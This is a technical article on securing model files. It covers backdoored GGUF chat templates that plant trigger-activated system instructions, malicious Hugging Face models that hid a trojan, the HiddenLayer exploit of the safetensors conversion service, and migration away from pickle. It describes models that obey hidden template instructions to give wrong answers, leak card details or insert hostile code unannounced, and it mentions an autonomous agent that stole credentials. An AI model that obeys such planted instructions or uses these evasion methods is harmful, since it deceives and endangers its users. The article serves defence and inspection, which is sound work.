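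The wrong answers were hard to spot. Asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the clean template correctly answered the priesthood, while the triggered one answered medicine. The averages combine very different results. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 97% correct to 0.2%, but Qwen3-4B still answered 68% correctly. Larger models in the Llama family followed the hidden instruction more completely. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions well are easier to exploit this way, but they haven't shown that one causes the other.

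Without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the model should answer as usual. In the agent tests, the share of ordinary tasks that a model completed still differed by up to 7.4 percentage points between the clean and dormant templates, which the study attributes to variation between runs. Trying out a model is therefore almost useless as a check unless the tester happens to type the trigger.

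With three models, accuracy after the trigger was between 2% and 10% in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Similar results are unsurprising, because each program ran the same template and gave the model the same text.

Existing defenses against hidden instructions did little. Most of them mark text from web pages, emails or tools as untrusted, but a template puts its instruction in the system message, which the model is trained to trust. One defense, which adds a warning to the model's instructions, cut the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks. Qwen3-8B resisted better than the other models, though rarely by refusing. In nearly half of the AgentDojo attacks that failed against it, it worked on the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction, and in others it ran out of tokens while still reasoning.

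Two demonstrations used real agent software. In one, card fields appearing on a web shop's checkout page triggered the attack, so the user did not have to type a particular phrase. In all four attempts, the agent sent the (fictional) card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In the other, a developer asked a coding agent to make an app "production ready", and in all five attempts the agent added a hostile script without mentioning it. These are too few attempts to estimate a success rate, but the demonstrations show that the attack can do more than corrupt answers.

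The researchers also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face. The site's scanners, including ones from the security companies ProtectAI and JFrog, raised no warning. The scanners check for malware and dangerous pickles, and these files contained neither.

### The malicious models of November 2026

Fogel's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (2026) still described the number of tampered templates in circulation as an open question in February. Düzgün's Malspark project gave a first answer on 26 November by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 226,310 of them contained GGUF files. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan read 572,184 templates without running them. It found five malicious repositories from two accounts.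 These repositories had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

An account called Mir2k published two of the five. Both claimed to be "uncensored" versions of known models, meaning ones that no longer refuse requests. The account prepared the attack in stages:

1. On 22 November it created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and had names of models that people expected to appear soon, such as Qwen4-27B.
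2. On 22 and 24 November it uploaded the two models. Each had a Windows program after the last tensor, but the templates were still clean.
3. On 26 November it replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new ones told the model to begin every answer with a command. If a user ran the command in PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands, it found the model file, extracted the hidden program and started it.

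The first replacement looked for the model only in a fixed download folder, and the second searched all the user's folders, so the attacker was apparently still improving the method. The hidden program let the attacker control the computer remotely, steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency on it.

The attacker hid the program differently in each file. In one, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would find nothing suspicious. In the other, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for. File size may also have helped. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face's documentation describes a malware scan that covers only files under 2 GB. One of the two models had 9 billion parameters, which would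 take about 5 GB at Q4_0's 4.5 bits per weight.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a model with 1.7 billion parameters and hid no program in them. When the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Malspark couldn't obtain the script, so its function is unclear. The attack required the model to follow the instruction and the agent to have permission to run commands. A model this small may not have followed the instruction reliably. In Fogel and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B included the visible link in only 39% of its answers.

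Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. Faisal reports that the company cited a breach of its content policy. The download count had reached 2,807 by then. People who had already downloaded the models still had them, and a copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library that day. KIberblick confirmed that the copy's hash (a number calculated from a file's contents) matched the malicious file's.

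The evidence doesn't support the figure of more than 2,400 "victims" in Düzgün's headline. One person or automated system can download a file several times, and loading the file doesn't start the hidden program, so the number of downloads is not the number of people or infections. The 1,946 downloads of the Mir2k models also include those from before 26 November, when the templates were still clean. Nobody knows how many computers were infected, if any.

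Five repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000, but this is a lower limit on how many are malicious. A scan finds the patterns its author thought of, and an attacker who uses subtle wording and a rare trigger would be harder to find than one who prints a PowerShell command in every answer.

### What changes with safetensors

The official safetensors library would have rejected both Mir2k files because of their trailing bytes. But it doesn't protect against a hostile template, which a safetensors repository stores in a separate file, usually `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`. The template is at least easier to inspect there, because anyone can read the file in a browser and the repository's history shows every line that changed. In a GGUF file, a ten-line change to the template looks like a new version of a multi-gigabyte binary file.

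### Inspecting a downloaded model

The following procedure takes a few minutes per model and doesn't require running the model. The inspection tool has to parse the file, so the tool should run in an isolated process like any other GGUF parser.

1. **Record exactly what you are inspecting.** Write down the repository, the commit and the file's SHA-256 hash.

2. **Extract the template from the file itself.** Read `tokenizer.chat_template` from the metadata of each GGUF file you intend to use, because the model page may show another file's template. Some files contain several templates under keys that begin the same way, so list all of those. For a safetensors repository, read both `chat_template.jinja` and `tokenizer_config.json`.

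3. **Compare it with the original developer's template.** Find the developer's repository through its official website, not by searching for the model's name. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that compares the templates in two GGUF files and prints the lines that differ. However, developers often publish only full-precision weights and leave the GGUF version to volunteers. In that case, compare the extracted text with the template file in the developer's repository.

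4. **Read every difference.** A difference doesn't prove tampering, because people also change templates for good reasons. Some organizations add their own instructions, and Fogel and colleagues themselves tested templates that make models refuse more harmful requests. The most suspicious change is a condition that looks for particular words in the user's message and then adds text to the system message. Web addresses, commands and requests to hide something from the user are also warning signs.

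5. **Calculate where the last tensor ends.** If the data section starts at position D, and tensor i has offset oᵢ and size sᵢ in bytes, the end is

   E = D + max(oᵢ + sᵢ).

   In the 288-byte example file, tensor `b` ends last, so E is 192 + 64 + 16 = 272.

6. **Compare that position with the file's size.** The example file has 288 − 272 = 16 bytes after its last tensor. This is ordinary padding, because it is less than the alignment of 32 and consists of zeros. The first Mir2k file had about 12 million bytes there. Check that the bytes really are zeros, since an attacker can set a large alignment to make a big gap look like padding. If a model is split into several files, check each one.

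7. **Use a template you have read.** In llama.cpp, the option `--chat-template-file` replaces the template in the GGUF file with one from a separate file. This removes the hidden instructions even if the inspection missed them, provided that the replacement is clean.

8. **Keep that version, and repeat the inspection before you update.** Someone who inspected a Mir2k template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the inspection, not that it is harmless.

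An inspector can do steps 5 and 6 before downloading the whole file, since they need only its beginning and its size, which the hub lists. These steps cover only the bytes after the last tensor, so a thorough inspector also checks the padding between tensors and compares the list of tensors with the developer's.

Automatic scanners help with large numbers of files. Malspark's gguf-radar checks templates and trailing bytes, and can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data. KIberblick advises reading gguf-radar's code before running it, and running it in isolation, because its repository has existed only since 27 November. Pillar also offers an open-source scanner for templates.

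Scanners that look for known patterns will miss some attacks. Fogel and colleagues propose flagging templates that loop through the messages, test the user's text for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. An attacker can disguise this pattern by splitting the condition across several blocks or storing the phrase in a variable. The Mir2k templates may not have matched it, because they added their instruction to every conversation and didn't need a trigger. Comparing the template with the developer's version would catch all of these, since any added line appears as a difference.

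### Whose job it is

Pillar reported its findings to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability but a matter of how its website displays templates. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio received the report on 20 June and answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading ones they can trust. The llama.cpp maintainers' advice to run untrusted models in a sandbox also leaves users to decide which models to trust. A sandbox would confine a template that escapes its engine, but it can't stop a model from giving wrong answers.

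LM Studio has a point that no program can judge every template, since the same sentence may be helpful in one application and harmful in another. But its search page didn't show the template, so users couldn't review it there. Hugging Face's display was misleading because a careful user could read a clean template on the page and download a different one, even though Hugging Face was right that its website contained no flaw in the usual sense.

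The hub is also the best place to review chat templates. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them, up from about 2,600 in Fogel's January count. That is an increase of roughly six a day, few enough for people to read each new template once. The site could then mark every file whose template nobody has reviewed.

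At a conference of the security organization OWASP, Fogel (2026) presented a proposal to let developers sign templates separately within CycloneDX, a standard for listing a product's software components. Quantization changes the weights, so a developer's signature on the original file can't be used to verify a volunteer's GGUF version. The template doesn't have to change, so a signature on it could remain valid through any number of conversions.

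## Converting a pickle checkpoint safely

Converting an old checkpoint to safetensors means later users don't have to load a pickle, but the person converting it still does. If the file is malicious, its code can run during that load, so the conversion should run in a process with no access to credentials or other sensitive data.

### The service that ran attackers' code

Hugging Face runs a public service that converts models on its hub, and its *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends the service as the easiest method. A user enters a repository's name, and the service downloads the pickled weights, converts them and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept. The requests come from an account called SFconvertbot. The service used `convert.py`, the script that Trail of Bits had warned about in 2023.

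In *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published on 21 February 2024, HiddenLayer researchers added code to a checkpoint of AlexNet, an image-recognition model. The conversion script loaded the checkpoint without restrictions, so the code ran. In a local test, the script then stopped before finishing because the old and new file sizes differed by more than 1%. The added code ran in the same process as this size check, so the researchers had it replace the check with a harmless function. Hugging Face's live service then converted the file and opened a pull request.

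A malicious checkpoint could have reached much more than the container it ran in:

- The bot's access token was in an environment variable that the checkpoint's code could read. The researchers did not take it.
- The service could connect to outside servers, so an attacker could have sent the token away. The researchers confirmed this by making the service contact a server of theirs.
- An attacker could probably have altered every model that the service converted afterwards. The researchers tested this only on an imitation of the service, where a function they had replaced stayed replaced after they reloaded the page.
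- Users who converted a private repository gave the service their own tokens. An attacker could have used these to read all their private models and datasets.

The bot's token was especially valuable because repository owners trusted the bot. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, including some that Google and Microsoft had accepted. Anyone could request a conversion of any public repository, so an unexpected pull request from the bot looked normal. With the token, an attacker could have posed as the bot and proposed altered weights to any repository, and owners can't spot altered weights by looking at them.

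An attack might not have needed the owner's approval. According to each request, the demonstration on the model's page would use the new file before anyone merged it. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated*, a change to the transformers library, also let a program look for an open conversion request and load the weights from it. For public models, the library checked that SFconvertbot had opened the request, but someone with the bot's token would have passed.

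HiddenLayer notified Hugging Face before publication and reported no case of anyone doing this. An earlier version of Hugging Face's script called `torch.load` without restrictions, but a copy of the service from the first half of 2024 already uses `weights_only=True`, which limits what a pickle can call.

The hub page for Hugging Face's conversion service, *safetensors/convert*, lists it as running and shows that staff updated the script nearly three years after setting up the service. But the current script still loads the checkpoint in the same process that has the token and opens the pull request, so the token's safety depends on restricted loading, which has had flaws. A safer design would convert the file in one process and open the pull request from another.

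### The conversion, step by step

1. **Get the file from the original publisher.** Check first whether the publisher already offers safetensors files, which would make the conversion unnecessary. Otherwise, record the repository, the commit and the file's SHA-256 hash. A copy from someone else's repository may have different weights, and converting it would preserve the difference.

2. **Prepare an isolated process.** Download the checkpoint beforehand, then start a container or virtual machine with no network connection. Give it read access to the checkpoint and write access to one empty folder. Keep out all credentials, including any Hugging Face token saved in the home folder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows what can happen otherwise. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent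 system, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

3. **Load the checkpoint with restrictions.** Use PyTorch 2.10 or later and set `weights_only=True`. If loading stops at a forbidden name, don't turn the setting off. PyTorch's security policy says never to load an untrusted checkpoint that way, even though it also recommends a sandbox.

4. **Keep only the tensors.** Find the state dict and leave out everything else. Save a list of all its names, shapes and data types before changing anything.

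5. **Write the new file.** The `convert_file` function in Hugging Face's script does this locally, as a user explains in the forum thread *bin to safetensors without publishing it on hub?*. Running the whole script is riskier, because it needs the user's token to open a pull request.

6. **Compare the two files in a new process.** Code from a malicious checkpoint could falsify a comparison made in the process that loaded it, as it did with the size check. Loading the pickle again could run the same code again, so the strongest comparison uses a reader that doesn't execute pickles, such as zTensor's.

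7. **Remove the old file.** Transformers will now use the safetensors file, but other programs may still ask for `pytorch_model.bin` by name. Delete it from the current version of the repository and from local caches. Older commits still contain it, so update any program that requests one of those.

If an attack succeeds despite all this, the attacker can put wrong weights in the new file but can't give it a way to call functions. Whoever converts the checkpoint should validate the new file's structure outside the container with the official reader, and discard the container.

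### What gets lost or changed

A training checkpoint often contains optimizer state, a step count and settings alongside the weights. If Hugging Face's conversion script finds an entry called `state_dict`, it takes the tensors from there and drops the rest without warning. If the weights are under another name, such as `model`, the script fails. Someone who wants to resume training has to save the remaining state separately.

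Checkpoints with custom objects are harder to convert. If the publisher pickled the whole model instead of its state dict, restricted loading will usually reject the model's class. The best solution is to ask the publisher, who already has the model's code, to save only the state dict.

Tensor names and shapes can change when a program loads a model and saves it again. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0* describes a feature that joins three matrices of an attention layer into one. Three tensors of shape [4096,4096] would become one of shape [12288,4096]. The values would be the same, but a comparison by name would show three missing tensors and one unexpected tensor.

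Converting a checkpoint can also change its data type without raising an error. MaxText, a library for training language models, has a converter that saves weights as bfloat16 by default to save memory. This would round a 32-bit weight of 1.001 to exactly 1. Older versions of Hugging Face's transformers library normally loaded weights as 32-bit numbers, so loading and re-saving a 16-bit model could double its size. Version 5 changed the default so that the data type is chosen automatically on loading.

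### Two layers that share one tensor

Many language models have tied weights, meaning that their first and last layers use the same tensor. The first layer, the embedding, turns each token into a row of numbers, and the output layer compares the model's result with each row to score possible next tokens. Sharing the tensor saves memory, and Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* explains that it also helps the embedding learn, because training signals reach the last layer more easily than the first.

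Safetensors doesn't record which tensors share memory because some libraries, such as TensorFlow, don't support sharing, and because sharing conflicts with lazy loading. Once a program has loaded one tensor and perhaps moved it to a GPU, safetensors can't make a second name refer to the same memory.

Consider a model with four tokens and two numbers per token. The names `embed.weight` and `head.weight` both refer to this tensor of 32-bit numbers:

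| Token | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 2, −1 |

The PyTorch checkpoint has two names but only one block of 8 × 4 = 32 bytes. The conversion goes as follows:

1. The script finds that both names refer to the same memory and that each covers all of it.
2. It keeps `embed.weight`, the first name in alphabetical order, and drops `head.weight`.
3. It writes one tensor of 32 bytes and adds `"head.weight": "embed.weight"` to the file's free-text metadata. Hugging Face warns that such notes are not enough to rebuild every shared structure.
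4. The loading program creates the model with its two layers tied and fills in `embed.weight`, which fills in `head.weight` as well.

PyTorch's ordinary loading function would still report `head.weight` as missing. The safetensors function `load_model` checks which of the model's tensors share memory and ignores the missing name if it has already loaded the same values under another name.

If the model's code doesn't tie the layers, `head.weight` really is missing. If a program continues despite the warning, the output layer keeps its random starting values, and the model is useless even though every tensor in the file is correct. Suppose the rest of the model produces the numbers (1, 2). With the right weights, the four scores are 1, 2, 3 and 0, so the model chooses token 2. With random rows of (0.1, −0.2), (0.3, 0), (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2), the scores are −0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so it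 chooses token 3.

Alphabetical order can also keep the wrong name. In many transformers models, the output layer is called `lm_head.weight` and the embedding is called `model.embed_tokens.weight`, so the script would keep the output layer and drop the embedding, which the library needs. To avoid this, the script reads the architecture from `config.json` and looks up which names the library can do without. If the lookup fails, the script falls back to alphabetical order without a warning.

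One alternative is to save a separate copy under each name. This works without special loading code, but the second copy takes about 1 GB for 128,000 tokens with 4,096 16-bit numbers each. If the loading program doesn't tie the layers again, further training will make the copies diverge. The only workaround offered in the forum thread *Using Trainer to save a Bartforsequenceclassification model* was to go back to pickle, an option that transformers 5 has removed.

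### Comparing the old and new weights

The comparison should start from the list saved in step 4. Hugging Face's script compares only the tensors it kept, so it can't detect one dropped by mistake. Its size check would miss this too, because the current version reports an error only if the new file is more than 1% larger than the original.

Each tensor in the original should have the same shape, data type and values as the tensor of that name in the new file, or as the tensor that replaced it if the two were tied. The new file should contain no other tensors.

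The script compares values with `torch.equal`. According to PyTorch's *torch.equal* documentation, the function ignores data types, so the integers 1, 2 and 3 count as equal to the same values stored as floating-point numbers. It also treats NaN as unequal to itself, so a perfect copy of a tensor with even one NaN fails the comparison.

PyTorch recommends `torch.testing.assert_close` for a more thorough check, but its default settings are too lenient for a conversion that should change nothing. The function accepts a new value y for an old value x if

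|y − x| ≤ a + r|x|.

For 32-bit numbers, PyTorch's `torch.testing.assert_close` defaults to an absolute tolerance of 0.00001 and a relative tolerance of 0.0000013, so a weight of 0.000008 could become 0 and still pass. Setting both tolerances to 0 catches such changes, and setting `equal_nan` to true lets matching NaNs pass. Comparing the tensors' raw bytes after arranging both in row-major order would also catch them.

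The last check is to run the model on the same inputs with the old weights and with the new ones, and compare the outputs. Both runs need the same model code, data type and hardware, with random features such as dropout turned off. The run with the old weights should take place in the isolated process, which can save its outputs as a safetensors file for comparison elsewhere.

| Check | What it can miss |
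|---|---|
| Names | Two tensors with their contents exchanged |
| Shapes | The same exchange, if the shapes match, or a transposed square matrix |
| Data types | Values that a program rounded to 16 bits and then stored as 32-bit numbers again |
| Exact values | A layer that the loading program fails to tie |
| Outputs on fixed inputs | Errors in parts of the model that those inputs don't use |

These checks also can't show that the original weights were good. If someone trained a backdoor into them, a correct conversion preserves it.

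### Further steps for GGUF

It is safer to convert the checkpoint to safetensors first, then make the GGUF file from the checked result. According to GitLink's *Commit Graph*, a mirror of llama.cpp's history, the project's converter has looked for safetensors files first since May 2023 and used PyTorch files only if it found none. Keeping the old checkpoint out of the folder therefore prevents the converter from unpickling it again.

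An unquantized GGUF file should come before a quantized one, because its weights can still be compared exactly with the originals. To compare them, the tester has to match llama.cpp's tensor names to the original names and reverse the order of the dimensions. For Llama models, the tester also has to undo the converter's reordering of rows in two attention matrices. If the original is in bfloat16, the GGUF file should use bfloat16 or 32-bit floats, because the ordinary 16-bit type can't hold values above 65,504.

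Quantization then changes most of the values, so the check is now whether each error is as small as it should be. In plain Q4_0, the scale d of each block is the weight furthest from zero divided by −8. The program divides each weight by d, rounds to a whole number and limits the result to between −8 and 7. Multiplying that number by d gives the approximate weight.

Suppose the weight furthest from zero is −0.8, so d is 0.1. A weight of 0.34 becomes 3 and comes back as 0.3, an error of 0.04. A weight of 0.79 would round to 8, but the maximum is 7, so it comes back as 0.7, an error of 0.09. No error should exceed the size of d, except by a tiny amount because the file stores d in 16 bits. Other quantization types need their own error limits.

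This test catches swapped tensors and misplaced blocks, but it can't distinguish a deliberate change within the limit from rounding. A second person can check for such a change by quantizing the same unquantized file with the same llama.cpp build and settings, which should normally produce identical bytes.

The quantized model's outputs will also differ from the unquantized model's. llama.cpp's perplexity tool can measure how far apart the two models' predicted token probabilities are over a long text. A large difference suggests a fault, but a small average difference doesn't rule out poor results on subjects or languages that the text doesn't cover. How much difference is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

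## Moving libraries and hubs from pickle to safetensors

Converting a checkpoint protects only the people who load the converted copy. To move a hub to a new format, library maintainers have to change what thousands of programs read and write without making existing models unusable. Hugging Face started doing this in 2022. Most of the popular new models don't contain pickle files, but many older repositories still do, and common libraries will still load them.

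### Five steps and their dates

A library can't simply start writing a new format, because people with older versions could not open the files. A safer order is to add support for reading the new format, prefer the new file when a repository has both, convert old models, write the new format by default, and only then refuse the old one. In transformers, the steps went as follows:

| Step | What changed | Date |
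|---|---|---|
| Read | Optional support for safetensors files | Late 2022 |
| Prefer | The library chooses safetensors if the user has installed the package, and from version 4.30.0 for everyone | By May 2023, then June 2023 |
| Convert | First recorded use of the conversion service | 7 November 2022 |
| Write by default | Version 4.35.0 | November 2023 |
| Refuse | Version 5.0.0 can no longer save pickle, though it can still load it | 26 January 2026 |

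Hugging Face was still "exploring" safetensors in early transformers release notes, copied by Safety CLI. When the audit results came out in May 2023, EleutherAI told transformers users that they probably only had to install the safetensors package, since the library would then prefer safetensors files. Hugging Face then made the package a core dependency, according to *github huggingface/transformers v4.30.0*, so every new installation would also prefer those files.

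Hugging Face deliberately waited before making safetensors the default format for saving. It wanted a few months of feedback first, and enough users with the package installed that even fairly old versions of transformers could load new models. GitLink's *Safetensors serialization by default* records the change on 31 October 2023, and version 4.35.0 included it days later. In that version, `save_pretrained`, the library's ordinary save function, wrote a safetensors file for any PyTorch model unless the program set `safe_serialization=False`.

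The release notes in *pypi transformers 4.35.0* list two symptoms for users to report: unexpected warnings about missing weights, and completely wrong or random results from a model they had saved and reloaded. Failing to restore tied weights would cause both.

The option to save in pickle format lasted more than two years, until version 5.0.0, which overctrl's *release notes* (2026) date to 26 January 2026. Removing it caused problems even for programs that had already moved to safetensors. alm0stsurely's *The Breaking Change* (2026) gives the example of LlamaFactory, a program for fine-tuning models, which passed the `safe_serialization` option on every export, whatever the format, and so needed a version check to omit it.

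A library with fewer users can skip steps in the move to safetensors. When developers discussed saving PyTorch models through Hugging Face's hub client library, one suggested on GitHub that the class involved could save only in safetensors from the start because it had so few users.

PyTorch kept pickle but restricted what a file can do when it loads. It introduced this restriction as the `weights_only` option in version 1.13 (late 2022) and made it the default in version 2.6 (January 2025). In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki told users of the test builds that dictionaries of plain tensors should load as before, but that whole pickled models would now fail.

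*PickleBall* found that of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that `weights_only` rejects by default. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. They include models for flair, a language-processing library whose maintainers kept the models working by turning `weights_only` off in the library's loading function. Someone who loads a flair model with that function gets unrestricted pickle even with a recent PyTorch, and may never see the setting.

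### What the owners of older models did

Casey and colleagues studied how existing repositories changed after safetensors appeared. From a list of almost a million repositories in August 2024, they selected the 1,032 that were created before September 2022, were last modified in 2024 and contained at least one model file. They went through the 4,889 commits that touched a model file and identified each file's format from its contents.

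Only 418 of these commits (9%) added safetensors files, and 95.7% of those merged a pull request from Hugging Face's conversion tool. Of the other 18 or so, three were made within six days of the first release by one person, who had contributed to safetensors and belonged to both organizations that owned the repositories. Most of the rest came after November 2023, by which time transformers had begun to write the format by default.

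The tool's activity was also uneven, with 131 conversions on 27 March 2024 alone. Casey and colleagues guess that this peak came from a new version of the tool, released after HiddenLayer's attack on the service, but they found no firm evidence. One organization converting a batch of models would produce a similar peak.

Of the repositories that adopted safetensors, 394 (98.7%) kept their old PyTorch files. That works out to about 399 repositories adopting the format, or 39% of the sample, and only about five removing the pickle files.

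Casey and colleagues also collected the tool's pull requests from 35,094 repositories across the whole hub. Owners had merged 13.9% of the requests, while 83.5% were still open. The share merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Of the requests made by Hugging Face staff, 93% were merged.

The open requests may reflect a lack of trust in the tool or the format, as the study suggests, but an unanswered request is weak evidence of distrust. Many owners received a proposal they hadn't asked for, perhaps years after they had last looked at the model. If owners had examined the files and rejected them, one would expect more requests to have ended without a merge than the remaining 2.6%.

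Few owners gave reasons. Only 27 requests had at least two comments from people, and these mainly concerned whether the converted file worked. Some developers reported files that were corrupt or would not load, and models that performed worse after conversion. One found that the converted file always behaved like the original model instead of the refined version. Another questioned the point of safetensors, and Hugging Face's developers replied by describing what an attacker could do with a pickle.

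One developer valued safetensors less as a security precaution than for its loading speed, writing that "Safetensors are loaded much faster into WebUI", a browser interface for running models.

The researchers also classified 418 posts and discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face (coincidentally the same as the number of commits). Many were questions about how to load, save or convert a file. Developers also compared the format's safety with pickle's, and one turned safe saving off because their model couldn't support it. Since the researchers found these posts by searching for "safetensors", the sample largely leaves out the many developers who had never considered the format.

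Casey and colleagues worry that safetensors may damage some models, because several developers saw worse results after converting. The format stores the tensors' bytes unchanged, so faults in the conversion or loading code are a more likely explanation. Tied weights are the obvious candidate, and Hugging Face's developers discussed them in one of the requests. An owner whose model breaks after conversion still has good reason to go back to the old file.

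The study can't be used to estimate the share of new models that use safetensors, because it excluded every repository created after the format's release. A new model first uploaded in safetensors doesn't need the conversion tool, so the 95.7% figure would be far too high for new models.

Even for older models, 39% is probably too high. The sample includes only repositories modified in 2024, and merging a request to convert to safetensors counts as a modification. An otherwise neglected repository could enter the sample because its owner merged the request, while a similar one whose owner ignored it would not.

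### How much pickle is left

Later counts seem to contradict each other until one looks at which models they cover:

| Source | Models counted | Share with pickle |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate cited by *PickleFuzzer* | Models in the open ecosystem, 2023 | 80% |
| *PickleBall* | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, March 2025 | 44.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, created July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% |

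The studies in the last two rows use almost the same popularity threshold, so the age of the models is probably the main reason for the gap. *PickleBall* includes repositories from every year, and few owners delete old files. Qin and colleagues include only repositories created long after transformers began saving safetensors by default. Their 9.3% is the better estimate for popular new models, while *PickleBall*'s 44.9% is better for popular models of any age, at least in early 2025.

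The methods also differ. *PickleBall* counted every `.bin`, `.pt` and `.pth` file as pickle. Qin and colleagues started from file extensions too, but they used Hugging Face's scan results where available and tested the rest. These checks excluded only about 6% of the suspected files, so wrong extensions alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

A repository counted as having pickle may also have safetensors weights. In *PickleBall*'s data, 21% of repositories had only pickle, less than half of the 44.9% that had any. (The paper elsewhere mentions 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27%, and doesn't explain the difference.) Some repositories with both pickle and other formats may contain no pickled weights. People who had fine-tuned Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 published safetensors weights along with a small pickle file that recorded their training settings, and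 one such file is enough for a repository to be counted as having pickle.

*PickleBall* found that repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025, but 1.7 billion of those, about 81%, were from repositories that also had safetensors files. The hub counts downloads by repository, so its figures don't show which file each program fetched, and a current version of transformers would normally have fetched the safetensors one. Repositories with only pickle files had just over 400 million monthly downloads, which is a better measure of downloads with no safetensors alternative.

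According to *PickleFuzzer*, monthly downloads of repositories with pickle had grown about fourfold over the previous two years, from 500 million. The whole hub was growing, including safetensors, so this increase doesn't show that pickle was gaining share. During *PickleBall*'s study, the number of repositories above the study's popularity threshold grew about sevenfold, from 2,296 to 16,661.

Estimates of how many models on Hugging Face use safetensors vary widely. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models, reports that 6.6% of those released with weights use the format, which would be at most about 130,000. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) gives more than 700,000 for the same year. In April 2026, Hugging Face wrote of "tens of thousands of models".

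*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories on 28 February 2026, so even 100,000 models would be under 4% of the hub. That share seems too low for a format that the hub's main library had been writing by default for over two years. The 700,000 figure is more plausible, but none of these numbers is explained well enough to settle the question.

### How a leftover file or a silent fallback undoes the gain

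A pickle left beside a safetensors file is a risk because some programs, and people who pick a file by hand, will still load it. The two files can also end up with different weights. Casey and colleagues describe a publisher who updates the pickle but forgets the safetensors file, so users get different models depending on which file their program loads.

Publishers who keep the old pickle file usually do so for compatibility. This was a fair argument in 2023, when many installations could not read safetensors. It is much weaker now, because transformers has included the safetensors package since June 2023 and anyone who must reproduce an old result can get the pickle from an earlier commit. Large publishers still keep old files too. *PickleBall* notes that Meta's repository for Llama 3.1 still had a pickle backup.

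Fallback loading is the more serious problem. A library that prefers safetensors looks for a safetensors file first and, if it doesn't find one, loads the pickle, often without asking the user. This works well when the publisher is honest, but as long as the program accepts both formats, whoever controls the files chooses which one it loads. A malicious publisher can upload only a pickle, and someone who breaks into a trusted account could delete the safetensors file and replace the pickle with a malicious one.

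Recent versions of PyTorch reduce the danger because the fallback normally uses restricted loading. The user then depends on `weights_only`, which has a history of flaws and gives no protection in libraries that turn it off, such as flair.

A single model can mix formats, because some libraries build a model from several modules and store each module's weights in its own file. A user of such a library could see a safetensors file for the main network and still load a pickle for the last layer. A GitHub pull request to one of these libraries added safetensors support to all the remaining modules, whose weights the library could previously save and load only as `pytorch_model.bin`. The pull request uses the example of LaBSE, a model for comparing sentences in different languages, which has an extra layer stored separately.

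### Requiring safetensors in code

A program can refuse to fall back. In transformers, the call looks like this:

```
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "organization/model",
    revision="the full commit hash",
    use_safetensors=True,
)
```

With `use_safetensors=True`, the library stops with an error if it can't find safetensors weights. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, has an option of the same name. The `revision` setting sets the exact version of the repository to load, so later changes by the publisher, or by someone who has taken over the account, have no effect.

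The option applies only to the call that includes it, so a program that loads a base model, an adapter and a separate image encoder must set it three times. It also doesn't affect code that calls `torch.load` directly. PyTorch's TorchFix tool finds calls to `torch.load` that don't set `weights_only`, which helps list the places in a large project that may still read pickle.

For stricter protection, a program that handles the weights itself can call `load_file` from the safetensors library, which has no pickle reader to fall back on. A team can also keep pickle files off its machines by downloading only the files it needs. The hub's `snapshot_download` function accepts a list of permitted filename patterns, such as `*.safetensors` and `*.json`, plus any others the tokenizer requires. This also excludes the pickled training settings, which aren't needed to run a model.

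Whichever method a team uses, it should test that the program refuses to load pickled weights. Pointing the program at a harmless repository that has only pickled weights should produce an error. If the model loads, a fallback to pickle is still enabled.

### Security, speed, defaults or automation

Safetensors was created for security, but security doesn't explain when most people adopted it. Warnings about pickle had been public for more than a decade. In the repositories that Casey and colleagues studied, `torch.save` was still the most common format in 2024, two years after a safer one became available. Most owners of older models did nothing even when a bot had prepared the new file and they only had to accept it.

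Speed had more immediate appeal than safety. EleutherAI advertised loading about 100 times faster on a CPU, though memory mapping defers much of the reading. Even the twofold speedup that *ServerlessLLM* measured is noticeable every day, whereas most users never encounter a malicious pickle. But the speedup was available from the start, and it persuaded few owners to convert their models by hand.

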